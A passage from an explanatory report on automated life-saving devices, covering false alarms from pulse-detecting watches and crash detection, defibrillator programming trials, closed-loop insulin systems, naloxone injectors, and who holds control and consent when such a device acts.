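Their own results weaken this criticism. They estimate that wearers would cancel 99.9 percent of alarms within 35 seconds, against 99.6 percent within 20. Emergency services receive only the alarms that nobody cancels, so they would get four times as many with a 20-second grace period (0.4 percent) as with a 35-second one (0.1 percent). Both percentages are uncertain, but they allow a rough comparison. Google's detector raised 1.43 false alarms per wearer per year before any cancellation, so among a million wearers the shorter grace period would add about 4,300 false calls a year. It would save at most about one more person,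 assuming the higher rate of arrests, 40 percent of them unwitnessed, and Seattle's survival rate for witnessed cases. That may still be a fair exchange if dispatchers can settle most false calls by ringing back.

Wearers in Google's studies also responded more slowly than Hup and colleagues' volunteers. They cancelled 90 percent of 31 false alarms within 15 seconds and 97 percent within 35 seconds, which implies that three alarms continued past the vibration stage and one became a call. With so few alarms, the difference could be partly chance, but Hup and colleagues' volunteers also knew that alarms were coming and had a reason to hurry.

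Hup and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they tested no alarms at night and nobody as old as the typical cardiac arrest patient, who is in their late sixties. The missing night data matter because Google's instructions list falling asleep on the arm, and taking off a watch that still registers a wrist, as two common causes of false alarms. A sleeping wearer may respond late, and nobody will feel the vibration of a watch on a bedside table. Hup and colleagues suggest a longer grace period during sleep, but this would also delay help for people whose hearts stop at night, when any companion is likely to be asleep too.

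### Who paid for the ski-season calls

In September 2022 Apple released new iPhones and watches with Crash Detection, a feature designed for severe car crashes. Skiers stop suddenly and fall often, and that winter their devices began calling emergency services from the slopes.

Dispatchers in Summit County, Colorado, received 71 automated calls from ski areas in one December weekend, none of them for an emergency, according to The Colorado Sun. Monthly crash notifications rose from 111 in November to 338 in December and 524 in January, Eastman reports in *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*. Other Colorado ski areas reported 15 to 30 calls a day. Emergency services in one resort area in Nagano, Japan, counted 134 false calls in about five weeks, most of them from iPhones, according to Digital Trends.

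Apple's devices gave users 10 to 20 seconds to cancel, about the range that Hup and colleagues recommend. Many skiers missed the warning because they were wearing helmets and layers of clothing or had their phones deep in a pocket. The counts exclude alarms that skiers canceled, so they don't give a cancellation rate, but they are a good reason not to expect people to respond as quickly everywhere as they do in a laboratory.

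Most of the burden fell on people who had not chosen the feature. Dispatchers rang each skier back, and if nobody answered, a sheriff's deputy tried again before asking the ski patrol to search. The New York Times' *‘My Watch Thinks I’m Dead’* (2023) describes a Sunday morning when 11 of the Summit County centre's 30 calls were crash notifications. During the same shift, staff were trying to get an ambulance through heavy traffic to a 78-year-old driver who was struggling to breathe. The centre's interim director, Trina Dummer, said the volume of calls threatened to desensitize her dispatchers. She thought Apple should set up its own call centre if it wanted the feature.

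Apple acknowledged that its devices had made emergency calls for people who had not had a severe crash or hard fall, and said the features had already helped save several lives. It released software updates in December and sent four employees to observe the Summit County dispatchers in January. The county's count still rose that month, though more skiers and more new phones may partly explain the increase. Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls* describes a later design in which the device waits 10 seconds after detecting a crash, then sounds loud whoops during a 10-second countdown.

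Some dispatchers thought the calls were worth taking. Suzie Butterfield, the dispatch supervisor for a different Summit County, in Utah, estimated in KPCW's *Apple technology helps local dispatchers handle skiing accidents* (2022) that the county received 20 to 25 fall alerts a day at the height of the season. According to AppleInsider's *iPhone 14 Crash Detection still sending deluge of false alarms from skiers*, she still asked skiers to leave the feature on, because someone could hit a tree and lie unconscious out of sight.

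### How emergency services treat a device's call

Dispatchers have to set their own threshold for sending help. The sheriff of Grand County, Colorado, told his operators to ignore crash calls from the slopes if nobody was on the line. He reasoned that none had been real and that another skier would usually see a serious fall. In the rule's terms, he judged both p and B to be low. But an unconscious person is also silent, so operators could ignore the very calls the feature is meant to place. Once a service ignores such calls, even a justified one brings no benefit, and a maker can't fix that by improving its algorithm. One company's false alarms can also make dispatchers less willing to trust calls from another company's devices.

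Finland's emergency response agency takes location into account. Maaseudun Tulevaisuus' *Yle* quotes one of the agency's managers as saying that a crash alert from a phone at a Helsinki amusement park doesn't automatically bring the fire brigade, whereas one from a remote road brings it on little evidence. This fits the rule, since a crash is more plausible on the road and there may be nobody else to report it. Smart devices place only 300 to 500 of the roughly three million emergency calls Finland receives each year. Most of the device calls are needless, and in Lapland checking one could take the area's only crew hundreds of kilometres.

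Recent reports from North America describe the same problem on a small scale. The false alarms often happen because someone has driven off with a phone on the roof of the car. A rural fire service in Manitoba received four automated iPhone alerts in 2024, eight in 2025 and 12 so far in 2026, according to Mondo's *Vatrogasci izlaze na teren, a tamo ih čeka samo iPhone*. Only four of this year's 12 were real crashes, and the service no longer sends a full crew to every alert. Its chief still advises people to keep the feature on, because a phone recently reported a collision between two trucks before any witness did.

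In Colorado, the Rist Canyon volunteer fire department estimates that it gets about five false alarms from phones and vehicles for every real emergency, but it responds whenever a dispatcher pages it (Salaz, *Rist Canyon Volunteer Fire Department Warns of False Automated 911 Alerts*). In July, Alaska state troopers, Forest Service staff and a medic took a boat to Kruzof Island and found a phone that had fallen from a quad bike, and the owner paid no fine (KCAW, *Dropped cell phone triggers emergency alert on Kruzof Island*, 2026).

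These services complain about two to five false alarms for each real emergency, far fewer than the 70 to 170 that Google's trial implies. But a crew that has to search a mountain road uses far more resources per call than a dispatcher who can ring the wearer back, so the ratio alone doesn't determine how many false alarms a service can tolerate.

Cars have a longer record. New models in the European Union have had eCall since 2018, a system that calls the emergency number after a crash or when someone presses a button. Dutch police counted 37,500 eCalls in 2025 and found that people had triggered three quarters of them unintentionally, according to AutoWeek's *Bijna 30.000 onbedoelde 112-belletjes door noodknop in auto's*. The button caused most of the false alarms. According to Waarmaarraar's *Bijna 30.000 onbedoelde belletjes naar 112 door noodknop in auto*, 83 percent of manual calls were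 not urgent, compared with 36 percent of automatic ones.

An automatic call can therefore be more reliable than one a person places, at least when the event leaves as clear a signal as a car crash. The benefit may still be small at first. In Finland, 80 percent of eCalls have been unfounded, and researchers estimate that the automatic system prevented one road death between 2019 and 2023, as Dawn.fi's *Tutkimus* (2026) reports. They expect it to prevent about one a year as more cars carry it.

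### Fewer errant calls or fewer missed arrests

Shah and Sunshine argue that a pulse detector for the general public must place very few false emergency calls. Unwitnessed cardiac arrests are currently almost always fatal, so a watch that detects only two thirds of them could still do a great deal of good, but only as long as dispatchers keep responding to its calls. Hup and colleagues add that false calls could discourage volunteers who respond to nearby cardiac arrests, and that repeated alarms could lead wearers to take the watch off.

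Google's watch misses a third of cardiac arrests, and the argument for higher sensitivity starts there. For someone who lives alone, a missed arrest is usually fatal, while a mistaken call may lead only to an embarrassing conversation with a dispatcher. Hup and colleagues propose that Google lower its detection threshold to catch more arrests and rely on the grace period to remove most of the additional false alarms. This could work if wearers cancel real false alarms as reliably as they cancelled the experimental ones, but nobody has yet tested this during sleep.

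The case for keeping false calls rare is stronger for a watch that anyone can buy. Even a small increase in the rate of false calls per wearer adds thousands of calls across a million wearers, and the ski-season calls led at least one county to stop responding to some of them.

The balance changes for people at high risk. If a group of wearers had cardiac arrests ten times as often as the general population, the trial's ratio of 70–170 errant calls per arrest detected would fall to 7–17, with no change to the watch. A lower threshold could then be reasonable if the sensor works as well on a diseased heart. Van den Beuken and colleagues also expect the best moment for an alert to vary with the clinical context and the goals of care. Google, however, excludes high-risk people, for whom errant calls would be easiest to justify.

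Letting wearers adjust the sensitivity themselves would solve only part of the problem. A wearer who chose the most sensitive setting would gain a greater chance of rescue, but most of the burden of the extra false alarms would fall on dispatchers and other callers.

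## What have devices that treat without asking taught?

In randomised trials of implanted defibrillators, patients whose devices acted less often did at least as well as those whose devices acted more often. For years, doctors had set the devices to treat early and at fairly low heart rates, because they thought any delay might lead to sudden death. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* reports that doctors accepted more mistaken shocks to avoid that risk.

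### How an implanted defibrillator decides to shock

An implanted defibrillator usually measures each heartbeat directly, through a wire inside the heart. It must distinguish between rhythms that can look alike. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart pumps no blood. In ventricular tachycardia, a faulty signal from the lower chambers makes them beat too fast. This may turn into fibrillation or stop by itself, and some people stay conscious throughout. In supraventricular tachycardia, the fast rhythm starts above the lower chambers and seldom needs a shock.

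*Consensus Statement on Optimal ICD Programming and Testing* (Wilkoff) describes the sequence of tests. The heart rate must first exceed a programmed limit and stay there for a programmed time or number of beats. The software then looks for signs that the rhythm is supraventricular, such as a gradual start, which suggests exercise, or irregular gaps between beats, which suggest atrial fibrillation. Many devices also compare the shape of each beat's electrical signal with a stored template of the patient's normal beat. If the device has a second wire, in the upper chambers, the software can check whether the lower chambers are beating faster than the upper ones, as they do in more than 80 percent of ventricular tachycardias.

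If the rhythm still looks dangerous, the device treats it. For many tachycardias, it first tries a short burst of rapid pacing, which usually causes no discomfort, and gives a shock if that fails. No setting of the rate limit avoids both missed tachycardias and unnecessary treatment, because some ventricular tachycardias are slower than the heart rate a fit patient reaches climbing stairs.

### Fewer treatments and fewer deaths

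The MADIT-RIT trial compared three ways of programming these devices in 1,500 patients with an average age of 63. All were at risk of sudden cardiac death, but none had received the implant because of an earlier dangerous rhythm. The American College of Cardiology's *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality Through ICD Programming* (2012) describes the design. The table shows the results over an average follow-up of 1.4 years. "Inappropriate therapy" means pacing or a shock in response to something other than a dangerous rhythm.

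| Programming | When the device treated | Patients with inappropriate therapy | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional (514 patients) | After 2.5 seconds at 170–199 beats a minute, or 1 second at 200 or more | 20% | 6.6% |
| High-rate (500 patients) | After 2.5 seconds at 200 or more | 4% | 3.2% |
| Delayed (486 patients) | After 60 seconds at 170–199, 12 seconds at 200–249, or 2.5 seconds at 250 or more | 5% | 4.3% |

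High-rate programming roughly halved the number of deaths. The delayed group also had fewer deaths than the conventional group, but chance could explain that difference.

Appropriate therapy fell too, from 22 percent of patients with conventional programming to 9 percent with high-rate programming. Withholding those treatments did not cause the many extra deaths that would be expected if each one had saved a life. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* (De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno, 2026) cites a later analysis of the trial that helps to explain why. When the device waited longer, many ventricular rhythms ended by themselves. The device still treated those that persisted, and patients did not faint or die more often.

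The reason deaths fell is less clear. Shocks can injure heart muscle, and both shocks and pacing can occasionally provoke another dangerous rhythm. However, Wilkoff reports that only 4 percent of the conventional group and 2 percent of the high-rate group received shocks, a smaller gap than the one in deaths, so avoided shocks cannot explain the whole benefit. Avoided pacing may have contributed, and so may chance, since the comparison rests on 34 deaths against 16. A pooled analysis of six studies, two of them not randomised, found a 30 percent lower risk of death with programming that reduced therapy, which is probably a better guide to the benefit than the halving in a single trial.

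### How the guidance changed

International guidance issued in 2015 made it the default for devices to wait before treating a fast rhythm. For patients with no earlier dangerous rhythm, the guidance (Wilkoff) recommends that the device wait 6 to 12 seconds, or 30 beats, and treat only rhythms above a threshold set between 185 and 200 beats a minute. At 200 beats a minute, 30 beats take nine seconds, whereas devices with conventional programming in MADIT-RIT waited one second.

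Wilkoff also suggests switching off the timer that some devices use to override the software's judgment, or setting it to several minutes, unless there is a particular reason to keep it. With the timer on, the device treats a fast rhythm that continues for long enough, even if its tests classify the rhythm as supraventricular. In one study, a three-minute timer led to needless treatment in 10 percent of supraventricular episodes. These rhythms are much more common than ventricular ones, so a timer meant to catch the software's rare mistakes mostly treats people who don't need it.

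Devices that wait too long to treat also harm some patients. In an editorial quoted by Stuart in *AHA*, Wilkoff accepted that the new approach would cause "systematic underdetection of some important arrhythmias" while improving survival overall. Doctors later reported adverse outcomes in patients whose devices followed the recommended settings. Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2020), in *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement*, revised the settings for particular makers' devices to reduce such failures, but kept the general policy. They point out that nobody knows which patients avoided a harmful treatment, whereas a device that fails to treat a deadly rhythm leaves a detailed record. Case reports will therefore tend to make waiting look worse than it is, which is a good reason to give more weight to the trials.

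### Defibrillators that worked but did not lower deaths

A defibrillator can correct a heart rhythm and still make no difference to how many people die. The Home AED Trial tested this with automated external defibrillators (AEDs) kept at home. *Home use of automated external defibrillators for sudden cardiac arrest* (Bardy, Lee and colleagues, 2012) describes the trial, which first appeared in 2008. The trial enrolled 7,001 people who had survived a heart attack affecting the front wall of the heart and who were not candidates for an implanted defibrillator. Half of the households received an AED, and the others learned to call an ambulance and start chest compressions.

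After about three years, 6.4 percent of the AED group and 6.5 percent of the comparison group had died. The devices themselves performed well. Across the trial, people used an AED on 32 patients. Fourteen received an appropriate shock, and four survived to leave hospital. There were no documented inappropriate shocks.

Few of the deaths happened in circumstances where a home AED could have helped. Of the 450 deaths in both groups, the researchers attributed 160 to a sudden arrest with a rhythm that a shock might have corrected. Of these, 117 happened at home, and only 58 of those were witnessed. If about half of the 58 were in the comparison group, saving all of them would have reduced that group's deaths by about 13 percent. The trial was too small to rule out a benefit of that size. A home AED also depends on a frightened relative remembering it and using it correctly, and the NIH's *Automated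 External Defibrillators and CPR Are Equally Helpful for Sudden Cardiac Arrest* (2008) describes the devices as underused.

Newer evidence from Japan suggests that the presence of other people matters. Nishiyama, Shimamoto and colleagues, in *Initial shockable rhythm detection among patients with out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, found a shockable rhythm in more than a third of arrests in nursing homes, and 97 percent of these patients received an AED shock. They suggest that early access to an AED may explain the result and call for further study of AEDs at home, though most homes, unlike nursing homes, have no staff on duty.

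An implanted defibrillator needs no bystander, but it can still fail to reduce deaths. The DINAMIT trial, which De Sensi and colleagues review, gave implants to some of 674 patients within 40 days of a heart attack that had badly weakened the heart. Twelve patients with implants died from a rhythm disturbance, against 29 without, but total deaths were almost the same in both groups because more implant patients died of other causes. Doctors can't always tell why somebody died, particularly when nobody was there, which makes the exact split uncertain but doesn't affect the total. A shock can correct a rhythm without repairing the damaged heart muscle that produced it, so De Sensi and colleagues warn against counting each appropriate shock as a life saved.

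### Insulin every few minutes

Unlike a defibrillator, automated insulin delivery acts all day. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and have to supply it themselves. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the body over years and can cause a dangerous build-up of acids within a day. Too much can, within hours or less, lower glucose enough to cause confusion, seizures or death, and a pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered.

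A sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes and sends the reading to a controller in an insulin pump or a phone. Many controllers use a model of the body to predict how glucose will change with different insulin doses. Such a controller chooses the dose that should bring glucose closest to a target, delivers only the next small portion, and repeats the calculation when a new reading arrives. An error in one prediction affects only a few minutes of insulin before the controller can start to correct it. Most systems are called "hybrid" because users still have to tell them about meals.

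Limits on the dose protect the user when a prediction is wrong. Control-IQ, made by Tandem Diabetes Care, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and stops its background insulin if the predicted level is below 70 mg/dL, the usual threshold for low glucose. When it predicts high glucose, it can add a correction dose, but at most once an hour and only 60 percent of the calculated amount.

A cautious controller can still be effective. *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* tested a controller that engineers had deliberately made less aggressive than their earlier version. In 36 adults, it raised the time glucose stayed in a healthy range from 61 to 69 percent and more than halved the time spent low. Automatic delivery was running only 90.2 percent of the time.

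If the sensor signal disappears for about 20 minutes, Control-IQ stops adjusting the dose and returns to the background rate that the user or doctor has programmed. When Omnipod 5, Insulet's stick-on pump, loses the signal, it delivers the lower of the programmed rate and its own recent automatic rate. Neither system simply stops the insulin, because a long interruption would be dangerous too. The user has to take over, which depends on hearing the alert.

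### How much the user should control

Omnipod 5 lets its user choose a glucose target between 110 and 150 mg/dL. In *First Outpatient Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*, 36 people tried several targets. Children spent 71.2 percent of the time in range with a target of 110, compared with 64.8 percent at 140. Participants tried each target only briefly and chose the lowest one themselves, so the difference may partly reflect who chose it. The setting lets people act on things no sensor can measure, such as a plan to go running or a fear of low glucose at night.

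The iLet, made by Beta Bionics, takes over most of these choices. The user enters a body weight and picks one of three glucose targets, and the software calculates the insulin doses. At meals the user reports only whether the portion is usual, larger or smaller, and cannot choose the dose. In a 13-week trial published in 2022, average glucose improved, and time in range was 11 percentage points higher than with usual care. Severe low glucose was more frequent with the iLet, at 17.7 events per 100 person-years against 10.8, but there were too few events to tell whether the device was responsible.

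The gain is close to that of Control-IQ, a more adjustable system. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven randomised trials and found an improvement of 11.75 points, or about 2.8 hours a day, but no clear reduction in daytime low glucose. The trials of the two systems recruited different people, so they can't show which design is better, but they suggest that people can give up much of the routine control without losing the benefit.

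Haddow, Harmon and Gilman (2015), in *Implantable Smart Technologies (IST)*, interviewed eleven experts about implants and concluded that a closed loop can increase a person's independence while also removing some of it. An insulin pump, for example, frees its user from constant calculation, but the user has to trust doses that nobody has checked. The user can, however, take off a pump in seconds, unlike an implanted defibrillator.

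Some people have built their own systems because they wanted more control than makers offered, or wanted it sooner. They connect a commercial pump and sensor to free software and set many of the limits themselves. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 users of one such system for six months, and the users' time in range rose from 67 to 73 percent. The users were motivated and their diabetes was already well controlled, and the study had no comparison group.

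*Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* describes the CREATE trial, which compared an open-source system with a pump and sensor that did not adjust insulin automatically, in 97 children and adults at four sites in New Zealand. After 24 weeks, the open-source group's blood sugar was in range for 14 percentage points more of the day than the other group's, or over three hours. No one in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar, although two people left the trial because of connection problems. Software written by volunteers can therefore be as effective as a company's, at least when a trial team supplies the equipment and support. The trial was too small to measure rare failures.

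### Who else can use a closed loop

The evidence now includes people who can't manage the settings themselves or have never had to. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* covers a trial of Control-IQ in 102 children aged two to five, in which the system added about three hours a day in range compared with standard care. Parents operated the system, and most families learned to use it through remote training.

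In type 2 diabetes, the body still makes insulin but responds poorly to it. The 2IQP trial, published in 2025, tested Control-IQ in 319 adults who used insulin for this condition. Over 13 weeks, time in range rose from 48 to 64 percent with automated delivery and from 51 to 52 percent without it.

Some insulin systems dose without asking the user about meals. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial of one such fully closed loop in 26 people on dialysis. Their glucose was in range 52.8 percent of the time with the system and 37.7 percent with conventional treatment. The one episode of severe low blood sugar in the closed-loop period occurred while the algorithm was not running. A single event can't establish a pattern, but it shows why trials should also count the hours when automation is unavailable, and why people who rely on a closed loop still need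 to know how to manage without it.

### Injecting an antidote to an overdose

Opioids such as heroin and fentanyl can stop a person's breathing. Naloxone reverses the effect if somebody gives it in time, but a person who overdoses alone can't inject it. Several groups have therefore built devices that detect an overdose and deliver the drug.

In 2021, engineers and doctors at the University of Washington described a wearable naloxone injector. One of them, Jake Sunshine, also worked on Google's pulse detector. The device follows breathing with motion sensors and injects the drug under the skin when breathing movements stop. The sensors accurately tracked the breathing of 25 people who were injecting opioids at a supervised facility. The researchers tested the full sequence separately, and only on healthy volunteers who simulated an overdose by holding their breath and keeping still. The device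 injected them, and blood samples confirmed that the drug had reached their circulation.

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Brigham and Women's Hospital has instead built an implant that monitors signs including breathing and heart rate. In 2024 the team reported that the implant had reversed 96 percent of fentanyl overdoses in pigs. The implant also alerts the user's phone so that a conscious user can stop a mistaken dose. Both devices remain prototypes, and no regulator appears to have approved an automatic naloxone injector for sale.

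A mistaken dose of naloxone does little to someone who has taken no opioids, which favours a low threshold for injecting. But in someone dependent on opioids, it can bring on severe withdrawal, and a person who goes through that because of a false alarm may stop wearing the device. Naloxone can also wear off before the opioid does, so a call for help is needed even when the injection works.

### What carries over to a watch

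The defibrillator trials do not show that a watch should wait longer before calling for help. Waiting helped patients in those trials largely because many of their fast rhythms ended without treatment, and treatment could hurt the patients. A heart in cardiac arrest very rarely restarts by itself, and a phone call can't injure the patient. The recommended wait for defibrillators is only 6 to 12 seconds, whereas Google's watch may take a minute and a half to start its call.

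The trials give a strong reason not to judge a watch by how often it acts correctly. Doctors once had plausible reasons to think that each appropriate treatment prevented a death, and only a comparison of death rates showed otherwise. Nobody has made that comparison for a pulse detector, and it would be very hard in the general population because the expected difference is so small. On the earlier, optimistic assumptions about survival, if a million people wore Google's watch for a year, there would be about 18 to 45 fewer deaths among them, out of thousands from all causes. A trial in people at high risk could be far smaller.

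The home AED results are more encouraging for watches than they first appear, because about half of the potentially treatable deaths at home had no witness and a watch could raise the alarm in some of those cases. Somebody nearby would still have to start compressions or bring a defibrillator.

An insulin system can correct a poor decision five minutes later, but a watch has only one decision to make about whether to call for help. A watch also has nothing like a background insulin rate to fall back on when its sensor fails. If the strap is loose or the signal is poor, the most it can do is alert the wearer that it isn't monitoring, so they don't rely on it.

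Defibrillator patients also have a doctor who can change the maker's settings, and Wilkoff urges doctors to do so. But better evidence is slow to change these settings, and many patients still have devices that doctors programmed before the trials. Google can change the threshold on every watch through a software update, without an appointment, so an improvement or a mistake could reach all wearers within days.

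## Who decides whether the device acts?

When a watch calls an ambulance for an unconscious wearer, nobody approves the call at that moment. Engineers have already set the threshold, the wearer or a relative has turned the feature on, and a dispatcher will decide how to respond. The table covers four moments for a watch with loss-of-pulse detection.

| Moment | Wearer | Maker | Doctor | Dispatcher and responders | If nobody decides |
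|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Turns the feature on or off, states age and heart risk | Chooses the default, the threshold and the intended users | Can advise the wearer | Can advise the maker | The maker's default applies |
| Grace period | Can cancel | Has already fixed its length and what counts as a reply | No part | No part | The watch calls |
| Wearer cannot respond | No part | Has already programmed the response | No part | No part until the call connects | The call goes ahead |
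| Help arrives | Can speak, if awake | Has already written the recorded message | May treat the wearer in hospital | Decide whether to send help, and whether to go | Local dispatch rules apply |

Doctors have far more say over prescribed devices, because they select the patients and often the settings.

### Setting up the device

Google leaves the choice to the wearer. Its pulse detection is "off by default", according to the Google store. Android Central's *How to enable Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch* explains that to turn it on, the wearer enters a date of birth, states whether they are at high risk, and scrolls through a page on how the feature works. These steps rely on honest answers. A doctor's diagnosis determines whether someone falls within Google's intended use, but the doctor takes no part in the setup. A son setting up the watch for his mother could answer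 the questions without her ever seeing them.

Apple decides for some wearers based on their age. Apple says Fall Detection turns on automatically if the birth date entered at setup makes the wearer 55 or older. On a new watch, younger adults get it only during workouts unless they choose to have it on all the time. If they upgrade the software on an older watch, they have to turn on the workout setting themselves. Two 40-year-olds with the same software may therefore have different protection because one of them bought a new watch.

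The age limit was higher when Apple introduced the feature. MacRumors' *Apple Watch Series 4 Fall Detection Feature is Off by Default* (2018) reported that it turned on automatically only for people over 65. Age is a reasonable basis for the default because older people are more likely to be badly hurt in a fall, but the default works only if the birth date is right. If the son enters his own birth date by mistake, his mother's watch may detect falls only while she is exercising.

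An Apple Watch automatically calls emergency services after a fall only if Wrist Detection is on, and Apple puts that setting in the Passcode menu. A wearer who turns it off to avoid entering a passcode may not realise that this also turns off the automatic call.

Many people never change a default setting, so in practice the maker decides for them. If a feature starts switched off, dispatchers don't get mistaken calls from the devices of people who never asked for it, but the feature does nothing for people who would have wanted it and never opened the menu. Switching it on by default protects those people but also enrols others who would have refused.

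### The grace period

During the grace period, the wearer can veto the device's action, and the maker treats silence as agreement. For most medical decisions, a doctor needs the patient's consent. But a person in cardiac arrest can't give it, so a system that waited for approval would never help the people it was built for.

The maker also decides what can stop the call. In the first stage of Google's check-in, a returning pulse or a movement cancels the call without any deliberate act by the wearer. Apple's software waits until the wearer has been still for about a minute after a hard fall, then starts a 30-second countdown. Someone nearby can cancel the countdown, according to iDownloadBlog's *How to enable and use Apple Watch fall detection*. That person may well know the wearer is fine, but may also mistake a collapse for drunkenness and cancel a call the wearer needed.

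The wearable defibrillator has the clearest override of these devices. It is a vest with electrodes that doctors prescribe to people whose risk of a dangerous heart rhythm is high but may be temporary. When its software detects a rhythm it would treat, the vest vibrates and sounds an alarm. A patient who is awake can press two buttons, and the vest withholds the shock for as long as they hold them down. If the patient passes out and lets go, the vest delivers the shock.

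The design uses the patient's grip as a test of blood flow to the brain. Someone who can hold two buttons is conscious, so either the alarm is false or the body is tolerating the rhythm for now. In both cases a shock can wait, and it would be painful. The test continues for as long as the patient holds the buttons, whereas a tap on a watch shows only that somebody was awake when they tapped. If a wearer cancels a call and collapses a moment later, the watch has to detect the emergency again. Train drivers hold a similar control, the dead man's handle, but releasing it stops the train, whereas releasing the buttons allows the shock.

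Some mistakes with the buttons are more dangerous than others. A patient who sleeps through the alarm, or panics and can't find the buttons, may receive a shock they didn't need. A patient who holds the buttons during a dangerous rhythm usually only delays treatment, because they let go when they faint. A bystander's mistake can be fatal, because the buttons work no matter who presses them. If a frightened relative holds them to silence the siren, the vest won't shock the unconscious patient. Zoll, which makes the best-known model, the LifeVest, therefore warns that only the patient should press the buttons.

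### When the wearer cannot respond

In a true cardiac arrest, the wearer has probably lost consciousness before the watch first vibrates. People pass out within about ten seconds, and according to Google's instructions, the background checks before the first vibration can take up to 20 seconds. Almost everyone who answered a request for approval would therefore be someone who didn't need the call. The system can't rely on a bystander to approve the call either, because many arrests have no witness.

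A maker could instead pay people in a call centre to approve each call, and the workload would be manageable. At the *Nature* study's rate, a million wearers would generate about 126 errant calls a day after the grace period. But a reviewer would have little to go on except the sensor readings, and ringing the wearer would only repeat a check-in that had already gone unanswered. On Shah and Sunshine's figures, a one-minute review would reduce survival by 7 to 10 percent in relative terms. On the optimistic assumptions used earlier, that would lose roughly one to five of the 18 to 45 lives that the watches might save each year. The reviewer would also do much of the dispatcher's job before the dispatcher heard about the emergency.

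So people have to exercise control before the emergency or after it. In *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability*, Kellmeyer, Cochrane and colleagues (2016) use "meta-autonomy" to describe the engineer's power to decide how much a device may do by itself. They write that one could argue this power leaves the engineer accountable, however independently the device behaves. For a watch, engineers choose the threshold, the length of the countdown and whose data to use for testing. Google says it sought feedback from dispatchers and paramedics during development, which gave them some influence over these choices but no power to refuse the calls.

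Control afterwards depends on what the maker can find out. Google invites wearers to explain the likely cause whenever they or the watch cancel a check-in, and it stores heart-rate and movement data when the watch detects a loss of pulse. Both sources concern alarms that the watch raised, so if it misses an arrest, there is no check-in to report on, and the wearer has probably died. The engineers will hear much more about false alarms than about missed arrests, and a maker that responded only to this feedback would gradually make its detector too reluctant to raise an alarm. To correct for that, somebody would have to compare watch recordings with ambulance or death records.

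The wearer has little control over the stored data. Google lets people request a copy through customer support. Turning the feature off doesn't delete the data Google has already collected, and the only deletion method its help page lists is deleting the whole Google account.

### Dispatchers and volunteers

In an ordinary emergency call, the dispatcher asks whether the person is breathing, what happened and whether a child is involved, and the answers help them decide whom to send. A watch can play its recorded message and give a location, but it can't answer these questions. An Apple Watch can also share the wearer's Medical ID, a summary of health information, but only if the wearer has allowed this in advance. If the wearer is awake after all, Google advises them to stay on the line and tell the operator that the call was a mistake.

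The missing answers matter particularly in countries where dispatchers also alert volunteers. Eversdijk, van der Eerden and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating smartwatch-based out-of-hospital cardiac arrest detection into resuscitation systems*, held four focus groups with 15 volunteers for HartslagNu, a Dutch network that sends trained members of the public to nearby cardiac arrests. Dispatchers currently rely on witnesses' accounts to keep volunteers away from dangerous or especially distressing scenes, such as those involving children. They couldn't do this for a call from a watch, so a volunteer might arrive to find someone who had set off a false alarm by sleeping on their arm, or the victim of a fatal car crash.

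Volunteers also decide for themselves whether to go. Many said they estimate whether they can arrive before the ambulance and sometimes stay home if they can't. They expected watch alerts to bring new obstacles, including locked doors, dogs, and a satellite position that doesn't show which floor the person is on. Some suggested adding the wearer's home address to the alert, although this could send volunteers to the wrong place if the wearer is out.

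The participants proposed that volunteers should opt in to alerts from watches, as they already do for alerts at night, and should train for them. They also wanted a direct line to the dispatcher, so that the first volunteer at the scene could stand in for the missing witness, answering questions and receiving instructions. The direct line seems the most useful of the proposals because it provides the information that the automatic call lacks, though only after someone has travelled to the scene.

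Most participants said they would rather respond too often than too rarely, though one was unsure about still rushing over "after 20 false alarms". These were experienced, highly motivated volunteers imagining a system they hadn't used, so they are probably more patient than the average volunteer. Eversdijk and colleagues also warn that labelling an alert as coming from a watch would help volunteers prepare for a locked door, but might lead some to assume the alarm was false and stay at home.

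### Consent given in advance

One argument for letting people authorise a device beforehand is that they can't decide during the emergency. Without advance consent, either nobody acts or a stranger decides for them. A wearer who turns on pulse detection makes a choice that still applies when they can no longer make one.

Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, supports this view. He considers it acceptable to hand a decision to a device if doing so preserves or increases the person's own autonomy. In his account, a device may choose the means to an end that people have set, as a driver-assistance system does, and with more safeguards it may set priorities among ends, but people remain morally responsible. A watch may therefore choose which lights to use when it checks for a pulse, but the people who set the threshold must judge how many mistaken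 calls are acceptable for a rescue.

Critics worry that consent given once can replace later decisions instead of extending the original one. Richter discusses Gilbert's work on implants that predict epileptic seizures and would act repeatedly based on one initial agreement. Gilbert wanted patients to be able to switch off such an implant at any time, even if it worked well. Kellmeyer and colleagues, also writing about epilepsy implants, worry that a person's autonomy may shrink as the device's grows, though they add that a patient tired of constant warnings might prefer to let the device act on its own. They describe this as "ceding (or perhaps delegating)" autonomy, a distinction that matters because people who delegate a task can normally take it back.

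Researchers who build adaptive brain stimulators have similar doubts. These implants deliver electrical pulses to the brain and adjust them automatically as its activity changes. Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues interviewed 23 researchers for *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (2020), and 74 percent raised informed consent as a concern. One doubted whether a patient could properly agree in advance to a treatment that, in effect, changes from moment to moment. Another suggested that the implant announce an adjustment so the patient could refuse it.

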